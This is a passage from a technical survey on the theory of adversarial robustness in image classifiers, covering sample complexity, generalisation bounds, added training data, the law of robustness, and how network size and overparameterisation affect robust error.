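At d = 3,072, √d / log d is about 7, which would be the ratio of robust to ordinary sample complexity if all the constants and ε were 1. It is better read as a growth rate than as a forecast. With ε = 0.25, the factor ε² alone lowers it to 0.4, less than one example. In the worked case, the largest entry of z̄ is about 0.75 after a single example, so the lower bound does not rule out any sample size. A budget of 8/255 also cannot be carried over directly to the model, because ε there is relative to class means of about 1. If 8/255 (0.031) were used as ε anyway, it would be below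 ¼·d^(−1/4), or 0.034, where one example is enough for robustness too.

The model also leaves out most of what distinguishes images from noise. Its inputs are independent within each class, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly related, and its best possible classifier is linear. Schmidt and colleagues show how much such details matter with a second model, in which every input is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each input to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so it needs no extra data. Rounding also helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

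### Dimension in uniform-convergence bounds

More general results restrict the class of classifiers instead of assuming a particular data distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs attached to the training examples. If it is small, training and test loss are close for every function in the class at once, which theorists call uniform convergence.

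Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, computed what an ℓ∞ attack adds. For linear classifiers with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the complexity grows by at most

εW·d^(1/q)/√n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and it is never below a constant fraction of this term. The term comes from the attacker's ε‖w‖₁, since W·d^(1/q) is the largest ℓ1 norm that the limit allows. With a limit on the ℓ2 norm, the factor d^(1/q) is √3,072, or about 55. With a limit on the ℓ1 norm it is 1, so the dependence on dimension disappears. For ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues limit the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input to r, and prove that the complexity under attack is at least a constant times

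r·( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared training inputs.

The second term has an explicit √d that ordinary bounds lack, but the first term can contain the same factor implicitly. If colour values are typically about 0.5, ‖X‖_F/n is 0.5·√(d/n), while for a perturbation of 8/255 the second term is 0.03·√(d/n). The attack then adds only about 6% to the bound, far too little to explain why the robust gap on CIFAR-10 is several times the clean one. Rademacher complexity also describes the worst function in the class, and the one that training finds may behave better.

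*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound on the difference between ordinary and adversarial complexity that does not depend on the network's width or depth. The tradeoff is that the bound shrinks at a rate of roughly n^(−1/d) instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. With 50,000 images and 3,072 inputs, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so adding data hardly tightens the bound.

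### Robust classifiers from outside the class

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, choosing the classifier with the lowest training error works for any distribution, given a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this method can fail under attack, even with a class of VC dimension 1 and unlimited data.

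Their construction starts from many inputs, all labelled "positive", whose sets of allowed changes do not overlap. Each classifier labels every point "positive" except for a few weak spots near some of those inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak spot. The training examples show which classifiers are robust near the inputs already seen, but not which have weak spots near the others. A learner that must choose one classifier from the class can therefore pick one that fails on new inputs. A majority vote of any three classifiers has no weak spots, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point. The vote is not in the class, so theorists call a learner that outputs it improper.

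Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension v, whatever changes the attacker may make, but their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in v. Two papers from 2026 remove this exponential dependence. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains robust classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, also take a vote, but over classifiers trained on every possible subset of the data, which is equivalent to including each example with probability ½. They show that the number of examples needed matches that of ordinary learning up to a constant factor.

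Their proof is short when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. We call a training example hard if the vote built without it misclassifies that example after some allowed change. For each of the q hard examples, we fix one such change.

1. At least half of the classifiers trained without a given hard example are wrong on its altered version. That is at least a quarter of all the classifiers.
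2. It follows that at least one classifier in sixteen is wrong on a fifth or more of the hard examples.
3. A classifier is never wrong on an example from its own subset, so one with r such errors must come from a subset that omits all r examples. Only a fraction 2^(−r) of the subsets do.
4. A class of VC dimension v can produce relatively few patterns of errors. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore occur often, while step 3 makes it exponentially rare as q grows. Both can hold only if q is at most 60v.

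With m examples, the expected robust error is then at most about 60v/m.

The two results don't conflict, because the new bound covers the worst distribution and the Gaussian model is an easy one. Linear classifiers without a constant term have a VC dimension of 3,072 when there are 3,072 inputs, so learning them on the worst distribution takes thousands of examples with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs somewhat more, but still far fewer than thousands. Robust learning can therefore need more data than ordinary learning when the distribution makes the ordinary task easy, but there is no general law that it does.

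The theorems are less useful for neural networks. A network's VC dimension usually grows with its number of weights, so for 36.5 million weights and 50,000 images the bound is far above 1. Computation is a second obstacle. Montasser proves that some classes require 2^(v+1) − 1 separate runs of robust training, however many examples there are. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among adversarially trained networks might reduce robust overfitting, but leave this to future work.

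### Adding unlabelled images

Adding data tests the data explanation directly. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) first returned to the Gaussian model and proved that the additional examples don't need labels. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples predicts the labels of the rest, and the learner averages yx using the predicted labels as y. If 80% of the predictions are right, the average is still roughly 0.6θ*, which has the same direction as θ*, and the noise shrinks as more examples are added.

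Their method for networks, robust self-training, follows the same steps. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar images from the larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection, and then trained a network on both sets of images with TRADES. Accuracy rose from the original TRADES network's 55.4% to 62.5% under their strongest attack, and from 84.9% to 89.7% on clean images. RobustBench still shows a gap of about 6.5 points between the two networks under AutoAttack.

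Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, to separate the value of images from that of labels. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels plus 500,000 unlabelled images gave more robustness than all 50,000 labels alone. Returns diminished, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images providing about half of the total gain, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make this trend hard to assess.

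In the comparison by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, extra unlabelled images also narrowed the robust generalisation gap, from 52 percentage points with ordinary PGD training to about 6. Early stopping improved the PGD-trained network by 8 points but did not help the one trained with extra images, which no longer showed robust overfitting. Most of the narrowing came from a worse fit to the training images, but test error also fell by 14 points. With early stopping for both networks, it fell by 6 points, which is a better estimate of what the new images contribute beyond preventing overfitting.

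### Adding generated images

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found that images generated from CIFAR-10 alone help with robust classification. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images, used the classifier to label the generated images, and trained a robust network on a mixture of original and generated images. If CIFAR-10 simply contained too little information for robust classification, the generated images should not have helped.

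Even very poor generated images improved robust accuracy slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 images of each class and drew a million blurry samples, which raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when they made up 20% of each batch. A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, was the best of the four generators they compared. With 100 million of its images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly above the 65.87% of an earlier network of the same design trained with additional real images.

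RobustBench has several entries for this architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because Gowal and colleagues describe them as the same model with and without additional data. The other recipes differ in more than the images. The network with 1 million generated images comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which also found that data augmentation improves robustness when combined with weight averaging. The last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

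The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million images raised robust accuracy by about two points, while 50 million images from a better generator raised it to nearly five points above that. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 shows the same pattern, with 60.73% for 1 million images, 63.38% for 100 million, and 67.31% for 20 million better ones. The number of images worth adding also depends on the size of the network, and scaling laws treat the two together. RobustBench does not report robust accuracy on training images, so these entries show better test results but not how far the robust generalisation gap narrowed.

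Because the generators learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifiers, those images must have contained enough information for much more than 57% robust accuracy. Earlier training methods failed to extract it. This weakens Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. Adversarial training needs more examples than CIFAR-10 provides, but a generator trained on those images can supply many of them.

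### When more data hurts

In the experiment with blurry samples, robust accuracy improved when real images made up 50% to 90% of each batch, but dropped when blurry images made up more than half. Gowal and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity, which means it can't learn the blurry images without performing worse on realistic ones.

More data can also harm clean performance, even when nothing is wrong with the data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) concerns the difference between robustly and ordinarily trained models, not the robust generalisation gap. A classifier with one weight w between −1 and 1 shows how that difference can widen. Let the loss be −y·w·x, let yx have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let the attacker move x by up to 1.5. If m is the average of yx over the training set, the robust training loss is −wm + 1.5|w|. Training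 therefore sets w to 1 if m > 1.5, to −1 if m < −1.5, and otherwise to 0, in which case the classifier ignores the input.

With one training example, robust training picks w = 1, the correct weight for clean data, about 31% of the time. This falls to 16% with four examples and 2% with sixteen, while ordinary training picks it 84%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time. The additional data give the robust learner stronger evidence that the attacker can overturn this feature, and that ignoring it is therefore the best choice under attack. This result depends on an attack budget larger than the distance from the average input to the decision boundary. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every network in the table trained with added images has higher clean accuracy than the one trained without them.

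## How large a network must be to fit the data robustly

More data can help only if the network is large enough to fit it. Three claims about size need separate evidence: that some setting of the weights fits the training images robustly, that training finds such a setting, and that the resulting network stays robust on new images. A few million weights can be enough for the first claim to hold, but some theorems about the third require so many weights that the count has hundreds of digits.

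### The law of robustness

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a limit on how smooth a model of a given size can be if it fits noisy data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is lower for smoother functions. With n training examples, d inputs and p parameters, any function that fits the data closely enough has

L ≥ a constant × √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

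A smooth fit, with L around 1, therefore needs about nd parameters. Fitting the same labels without any regard for smoothness needs only about n. The theorem has three premises:

- The labels are noisy, and the function fits them better than the noise allows. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and a random 10% of them are flipped. The best possible prediction is then 0.8 or −0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.36. A training error clearly below 0.36 means that the function has fitted some of the flips.
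- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. If they have a length of about 1, this means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within roughly L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs have this property, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere.
- The weights are bounded, and the output changes smoothly with them. Otherwise a single weight with unlimited digits could encode the whole training set.

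The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that any one of them fits the noise:

1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its values vary by only about L/√d, so it can match the label noise only by luck. The probability that it does so on n examples is about e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
2. With p bounded weights, rounded finely, there are about e^p different functions, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
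3. For one of these functions to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. If all the constants were 1, L would have to be at least 3.7 for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and 2.1 for a WideResNet-28-10. The constants are unknown, so only the ratio between the bounds is informative. Quadrupling the number of weights halves the bound.

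### Applying the law to images

The dimension that matters is probably smaller than d, the number of input coordinates. If the data fill only a k-dimensional subspace, smooth functions vary by about L/√k, and k replaces d in the law. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, cite evidence that about 10 numbers can represent a handwritten digit from MNIST, which has 784 pixels. With 60,000 training images, replacing 784 with 10 lowers the threshold from 47 million parameters to 600,000. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 100, the threshold would be 5 million parameters, which a ResNet-18 exceeds.

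Isoperimetry may also fail for images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves a weaker bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d. For a WideResNet-28-10 this is about 0.04, so it rules out very little. The paper concludes that a smooth fit on a general distribution may not need nd parameters. It also covers other norms, whereas Bubeck and Sellke use only the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7.

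A small Lipschitz constant L is sufficient for robust classification but not necessary. It is sufficient because, if a classifier's output is m above the decision threshold, changing the input by less than m/L cannot flip its answer. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose all positive examples are at 1 on the number line and all negative ones at −1. The function f(x) = x has L = 1, while a function that equals 1000x near zero and levels off at 1 and −1 has L = 1,000. Both resist every change smaller than 1, because the second function is steep only near zero, where there are no data. A network could therefore be robust with fewer weights than the law requires for smoothness.

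The law also gives no bound if the labels have no noise. CIFAR-10's labels are mostly right, although one-hot labels may act like noise under attack if Dong and colleagues are right about ambiguous images.

The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. With more than nd parameters, the bound no longer rules out such a fit, but the theorem does not construct one or show that training would reach it. A WideResNet-70-16 has more than 1.5 × 10⁸ weights, yet the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has only 57% robust accuracy.

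### Counting the weights for a robust fit

Other theorems count the weights needed to classify the training set correctly under attack, without requiring smoothness. Li and colleagues prove that if the two classes are far enough apart relative to the budget, a ReLU network with about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can classify n training examples of dimension d correctly under every allowed change. The count is plausible because a network can store each training image as d numbers and check whether the input is within the budget of that image.

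Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) show in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that this much capacity is necessary in one sense. They prove that any architecture that can robustly fit every set of n well-separated points with every possible labelling has a VC dimension at least of order nd. A VC dimension of order n log n is enough for ordinary fitting.

A geometric argument explains the factor d. If d points lie in a tiny cluster, in general position, then for any labelling of them some flat surface separates the positive points from the negative ones. We can place a positive training example on the positive points' side and a negative example on the other, so that the balls of allowed changes around them nearly touch the surface. Near the surface, each ball is almost a half-space, so it covers all the points on its side. A network robust on these two examples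 must therefore label all d points correctly. Two examples thus determine d labels, and n examples determine about nd/2.

A VC dimension of nd does not always require nd weights. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights in H layers is at most about H·W·log W, so a network of fixed depth needs about nd weights, ignoring the logarithm. If depth can also grow, fewer weights might be enough, and the best lower bound Li and colleagues prove is only of order √(nd), or about 12,000 weights for CIFAR-10. For a WideResNet-28-10, H·W is about a billion, so the VC argument does not rule out a robust fit even though the network has only nd/4 weights.

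Real networks fit CIFAR-10 robustly with far fewer than nd weights. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained WideResNets of depth 34 with PGD at 8/255. At widths 1, 2, 5 and 10, robust training accuracy was 64.19%, 79.82%, 97.37% and 99.57%. The network of width 5 has roughly 11 million weights, less than a tenth of nd. The theorems cover the hardest possible datasets and labellings, so these results don't contradict them, but they do show that nd is a poor estimate of the size needed to fit real images robustly.

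### Whether training finds the fit

A robust fit is of no use if gradient descent cannot reach it. Gao and colleagues proved one of the first convergence results for adversarial training of neural networks by making the network extremely wide. Write τ for the target accuracy of the training loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a very wide network, a tiny change to each weight is enough to change the output substantially. The weights can therefore stay close to their random starting values, where the output is almost linear in them. For a fixed altered image, the loss is then almost convex in the weights.
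2. Each training step is treated as a round of a game. The attacker picks altered images, which determine that round's loss function, and the network pays the loss and takes a gradient step.
3. A standard result on such games, from online learning, applies to convex losses even if the attacker picks them after seeing the weights. The network's average loss over many rounds is at most τ above what the best fixed weights would have paid.
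4. Those fixed weights never pay more than their robust loss, whichever attack is used. If some weights near the start have a low robust loss, training must reach a low loss under the attack at some point.

This argument avoids the difficulty with Danskin's theorem because it does not require a perfect attack or a differentiable robust loss. However, its guarantee is weaker, since it covers only the attack used in training. A network trained against FGSM could satisfy this guarantee even after catastrophic overfitting.

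For a network with H layers, the third step requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where R measures how far the weights may move. If R = 1, H = 2, τ = 0.1 and the constant factor is 1, each layer needs about 650 billion units. By comparison, the widest layers of a WideResNet-28-10 have 640 filters. The fourth step requires an even wider network, because the proof that suitable weights exist near the initial ones needs a width exponential in the number of inputs.

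Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d for two-layer ReLU networks. They scale all inputs to length 1, assume that any two training inputs are at least δ apart, and let the attacker move each by up to ρ. They then construct the robust function

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_iᵀx),

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is within ρ of the training input x_i, and close to 0 when x is farther than δ − ρ from it. Near a training input, all the terms except its own almost vanish, so f* returns the correct label.

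A wide network can approximate f* with weights close to their starting values, but the approximation has to hold at every input the attacker might choose, not just at the n training inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a network of width m, it fails at any given input with probability at most of order e^(−m^(1/3)). This probability is small enough that the approximation can hold at every point of a fine grid of inputs, with high probability, without an exponential width.

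The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), where γ is at most δ(δ − 2ρ). For random inputs, δ is about 1.22, so with ρ = 0.05 the largest possible γ is 1.37. If the closest pair of inputs is only 0.2 apart, this maximum drops to 0.02. With n = 50,000, τ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the polynomial q can have degree as high as 408, and the proof bounds its coefficients by roughly (48n/τ)¹⁰⁰. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the required width is exponential in 1/γ and does not reduce to the width required for ordinary training as ρ goes to zero.

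Practical networks are outside this regime in their behaviour as well as their width. In the proofs, each unit's weights hardly move relative to their initial size, so the network's features stay nearly random, whereas useful image classifiers learn their features. Practical classifiers are also deep, but in the bound of Gao and colleagues, extra depth only increases the required width.

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) also covers new data in the same regime. It proves that a wide two-layer ReLU network can get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust test loss that any function could achieve. The proof requires enough data, early stopping and an attack that always finds the worst-case perturbation. Unlike the previous two results, it doesn't require separation between training inputs, but it covers only the very beginning of training, before robust overfitting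 sets in.

A low robust loss also does not guarantee a low robust error unless the decision threshold is well chosen. Suppose a positive example is at 1, a negative one is at −1, and the attacker can move either to the other's position. Outputs of 0.01 at 1 and −0.01 at −1 give a loss very close to the best possible, but with a threshold of 0 the attacker can flip both answers. Moving the threshold to −0.02 makes every answer positive and halves the robust error. Li and Telgarsky prove that, with the best threshold, the robust error approaches its minimum as the robust loss does.

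### From the law to the robust generalisation gap

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust test error. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make a connection through squared loss. If the attacker can move an input by ρ, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lρ. Let R̂ be the clean training loss and σ² the label noise. The robust training loss is then at most (√R̂ + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have a loss below σ², with or without an attack. Subtracting gives

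robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂ + Lρ)².

When 10% of the labels are flipped, σ² = 0.36. If R̂ = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, so a smooth function that fits the noise has a robust generalisation gap. But the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.32 when ρ = 0, so it describes ordinary overfitting and does not explain why the gap is larger under attack.

More and colleagues then combine this with an upper bound on the gap, based on Rademacher complexity, to find how large L must be. Over all Lipschitz functions, L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), the same order as without an attack. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ and weakens as ρ increases.

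Neither version determines how large a network must be. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the first version gives almost no information. The second applies only if the training loss is below σ² by more than a multiple of n^(−1/d). Here n^(−1/d) is nearly 1, and σ² cannot exceed 1. As More and colleagues note, their bounds do not include the number of parameters. That number would enter only through an extra assumption such as isoperimetry.

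### When robustness on new data needs an enormous network

Li and colleagues address network size directly. Whenever two classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists for budgets below r. One example compares the distances from x to the two classes A and B:

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)).

The robust classifier is fairly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. A network may still need a huge number of weights to represent it, even when a hyperplane separates the classes.

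Their construction starts from a regular grid of points on the surface x_d = ½ inside the unit cube, with neighbours at least 2r apart. Each grid point gets an arbitrary label. Positive points move up from the surface by a tiny distance, and negative points move down by the same distance. A linear classifier that checks whether x_d is above ½ then makes no errors on clean data. But an attacker can push any point across the surface, so the classifier fails on every point under attack.

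A robust classifier must give the right label even when the attacker moves a point back to the surface, where its height no longer indicates the label, so it must reproduce the whole arbitrary pattern of labels. With ten grid positions per coordinate and d = 10, there are a billion points to label. Li and colleagues use a VC-dimension argument to show that, for some pattern, every ReLU network with fewer than about (2r)^(−(d−1)/6) weights has robust test error above a fixed constant. For r = 0.05 and d = 3,072, this bound is about 10⁵¹² weights. The required number of parameters also grows exponentially with d for any class of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters.

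About nd weights are enough to fit the training data robustly, but in this construction robust generalisation takes exponentially many. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because their expressive power is limited, not because current algorithms are weak. The construction only weakly supports this conjecture, because its labels follow no rule. Learning them would also take exponentially many examples, so the theorem cannot separate the effect of too few weights from that of too few examples. Objects in photographs also remain recognisable after a change of 8/255, which suggests that their labels do not depend on cues that such a small change would destroy.

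For data on a k-dimensional curved surface, or manifold, Li and colleagues prove that a network size roughly exponential in k is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The necessary size grows as (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2). For MNIST, with d = 784, k = 10 and the usual budget of r = 0.3, this is less than one weight, so the lower bound does not restrict networks for the only dataset whose intrinsic dimension Li and colleagues cite. The bound is also consistent with the guarantee of Li and Telgarsky, who place no upper limit on the width.

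### Clean generalisation with robust overfitting

Long adversarial training usually produces a network with good clean accuracy and a near-perfect robust fit to the training images, but poor robustness on new ones. Li and Li show how little a network needs to reach this outcome. They start with a network that classifies clean images well but is easy to attack, and change its output only within the attack budget around each training image, where it becomes that image's correct label. The new classifier is perfectly robust on the training set and remains accurate on clean test images. Near a new image, however, it behaves almost everywhere like the original network, so an attack still succeeds.

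The change requires about nd extra weights, because each training image needs a small sub-network that measures the distance to it. A classifier that is robust on new data can require exponentially many weights in the worst case. Li and Li suggest that this difference in size may lead adversarial training to memorise. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) similarly attributes the lack of robustness after ordinary training to a network fitting simple features first and ignoring robust ones that are more complex.

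But a solution with few parameters may exist without training finding it, so Li and Li analyse gradient descent on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches. One patch holds the signal, which is a fixed direction multiplied by the label and a strength α, and the others hold random noise. The attacker can only shift the signal patch along the signal direction, by an amount δ slightly below α. The network has two layers and raises each unit's response to a patch to a power q of at least 3.

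Suppose that α = 10, δ = 9.9 and q = 3. A unit with weight 0.1 along the signal contributes (10 × 0.1)³ = 1 on a clean input, but only (0.1 × 0.1)³ = 0.000001 under attack. To contribute 1 under attack, the weight would have to grow to 10. Training goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal first, because it appears in every example, while each noise pattern appears in only one. The weight along the signal grows until clean inputs are classified well.
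2. This growth almost stops. Clean examples already have a low loss, and under attack too little of the signal remains to produce a useful gradient.
3. The network lowers the remaining loss by memorising the noise patches of each training example, which the attacker cannot change.

Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both approach zero as the dimension grows, while robust test error is at least about ½. On a new input, the attack removes nearly all the signal, and the noise patterns memorised during training don't help the network classify that input.

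In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network scored 100% on the training set with and without an attack. On test data it scored 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one. However, the simulation used α = δ = 10, which let the attacker erase the signal completely and make the two classes identical, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. The low score therefore does not show that training missed a robust solution.

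The theorem keeps δ below α, so a robust solution exists in its setting. Its main limitation is the assumption that the attacker cannot alter the noise, which makes memorised noise perfectly reliable during training. A real attacker can change every pixel, including those a network has memorised. The three phases are still a plausible account of how a network can learn enough for clean accuracy and then memorise the rest.

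The experiments on real images only partly agree with the theory. The smallest networks trained on MNIST gave every image the same label under adversarial training, although ordinary training worked. As the networks grew, robust training error fell while the robust generalisation gap stayed large, as expected if memorising the training data takes a smaller network than classifying new images robustly. But Li and Li also report that the gap gradually shrank as the networks grew further, even though their sizes were nowhere near exponential in the number of pixels.

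## When extra parameters help or harm robustness in solvable models

Bounds on network size do not explain why the robust generalisation gap shrank as Li and Li's networks grew. Other theorists have studied simple models whose robust test error they can calculate, mainly linear models and very wide networks that behave almost like them. Only some of these models become easier to attack as they grow.

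### Adding inputs to a linear regression

A linear regression predicts a number y as wᵀx, with an error e = y − wᵀx. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the worst change within an ℓp budget of ε raises the squared error from e² to exactly

(|e| + ε‖w‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The damage from an ℓ2 attack thus depends on ‖w‖₂, and the damage from an ℓ∞ attack on ‖w‖₁, as with linear classifiers. If R is the average squared error without an attack, the average under attack is between one and two times R + ε²‖w‖_q², where q is 2 for an ℓ2 attack and 1 for an ℓ∞ attack. A model can therefore predict well without an attack and still be fragile if ‖w‖_q is large.

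One of their examples has many weak inputs. The target y has variance 1, and each of the d inputs equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d. Giving every input the coefficient 1/√d averages the noise away. For every d, ‖w‖₂ is 1, but ‖w‖₁ is √d. With ε = 0.1, the squared errors are:

| Inputs | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 100.2 |

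Always predicting zero has an error of 1, so the extra inputs help against the ℓ2 attack but severely reduce robustness to the ℓ∞ attack. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations with trained models, the clean error and the ℓ2 error also fell while the ℓ∞ error rose as they added inputs beyond the number of training examples.

The example also depends on scale, because the inputs shrink as d grows but the attacker's budget does not. At d = 10,000, the attacker can change each input by about seven times its typical size. If each input were instead y plus noise of variance 1, coefficients of 1/d would suffice, ‖w‖₁ would stay at 1, and the error under the ℓ∞ attack would fall towards 0.01. Adding parameters in linear regression also means adding inputs, which give the attacker more to change, whereas widening an image classifier adds only parameters.

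### Memorising noise

The coefficients can also grow because the model memorises label noise. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study ordinary training with more input features than examples, where the model is the interpolating solution with the smallest ‖w‖₂. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, and unless the noise is very small, they prove that as n grows, the clean error (excluding label noise) goes to zero but the error under any fixed ℓ2 budget goes to infinity, even though the true coefficients remain robust.

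In a simplified case, a few strong inputs carry the signal, and p weak inputs have variance v each. The model memorises the noise through small coefficients on the weak inputs. The weak parts of different examples are almost at right angles, so memorising the noise in one example barely affects the others. For noise of variance σ², memorisation adds about nσ²/p to the clean error and nσ²/(pv) to ‖w‖₂². With n = 1,000, σ² = 1, p = 1,000,000 and v = 0.00001, these increases are about 0.001 and 100. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along w then adds about 1 to the squared error, a thousand times the increase in clean error.

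But adding more weak inputs of the same variance lowers both quantities, so the number of parameters is not the cause. Benign overfitting requires pv to be much smaller than n, because otherwise the weak inputs also distort the useful coefficients, and this same condition makes ‖w‖₂ large. Without label noise, the interpolating solution is a projection of the true coefficients, so its norm can't exceed theirs. Hao and Zhang say their theorem disproves the conjecture, suggested by the law of robustness, that benign overfitting in large models also improves robustness. The theorem doesn't contradict the law itself, which gives only a necessary condition.

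They also consider ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₂² to the loss. If the input variances and the true coefficients decay slowly enough, no λ gives both a low robust error and a clean error that falls as fast as without the penalty. This result does not rule out a penalty that keeps the robust error bounded while the clean error goes to zero more slowly.

Hao and Zhang extend their first theorem to very wide two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the nearly linear regime of Gao and colleagues' convergence proof. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that the assumptions effectively turn the network into a linear model. They analyse deeper networks with ordinary training and a fixed number of inputs d. For a target function with smoothness s ≥ 1, roughly the number of derivatives it has, no method can achieve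 a robust error below the order of

ε² + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Early stopping reaches this rate, but the robust error diverges if training continues until the network interpolates noisy data.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that theorems about particular interpolating methods do not rule out that another is robust. With few input variables and plenty of data, no interpolating method can be robust. For example, if 10,000 training points are spread evenly over a unit square and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, about 79 training points are within reach, and an interpolating model returns the noisy label at each one. The attacker can move to the worst of these points and cause a squared error of about seven times the noise variance, however the model behaves elsewhere. This argument fails if training points are farther apart than the budget,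 as images usually are.

### Interpolation without noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that the interpolating solution can be less robust than the solution with the best ridge penalty, even when every label is exact. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's noiseless result, which shows only that the robust error stays bounded.

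Their first model is a linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs, ordinary training and true coefficients of length 1. The attacker may only move inputs at right angles to the true coefficients, so the correct answer never changes. If R is the clean error and O is the length of the learned coefficients' component at right angles to the true ones, the robust error is

R + ε²O² + ε·√(8/π)·O·√R.

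With four times as many inputs as examples, the interpolating solution recovers only a quarter of the true coefficients. The clean error R is then 0.75, O² is about 0.19, and the robust error at ε = 0.4 is 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting zero. Halving all the learned coefficients raises the clean error to 0.81 but lowers the robust error to 0.94. A ridge penalty has a similar effect, and the best penalty grows with the ratio of inputs to examples.

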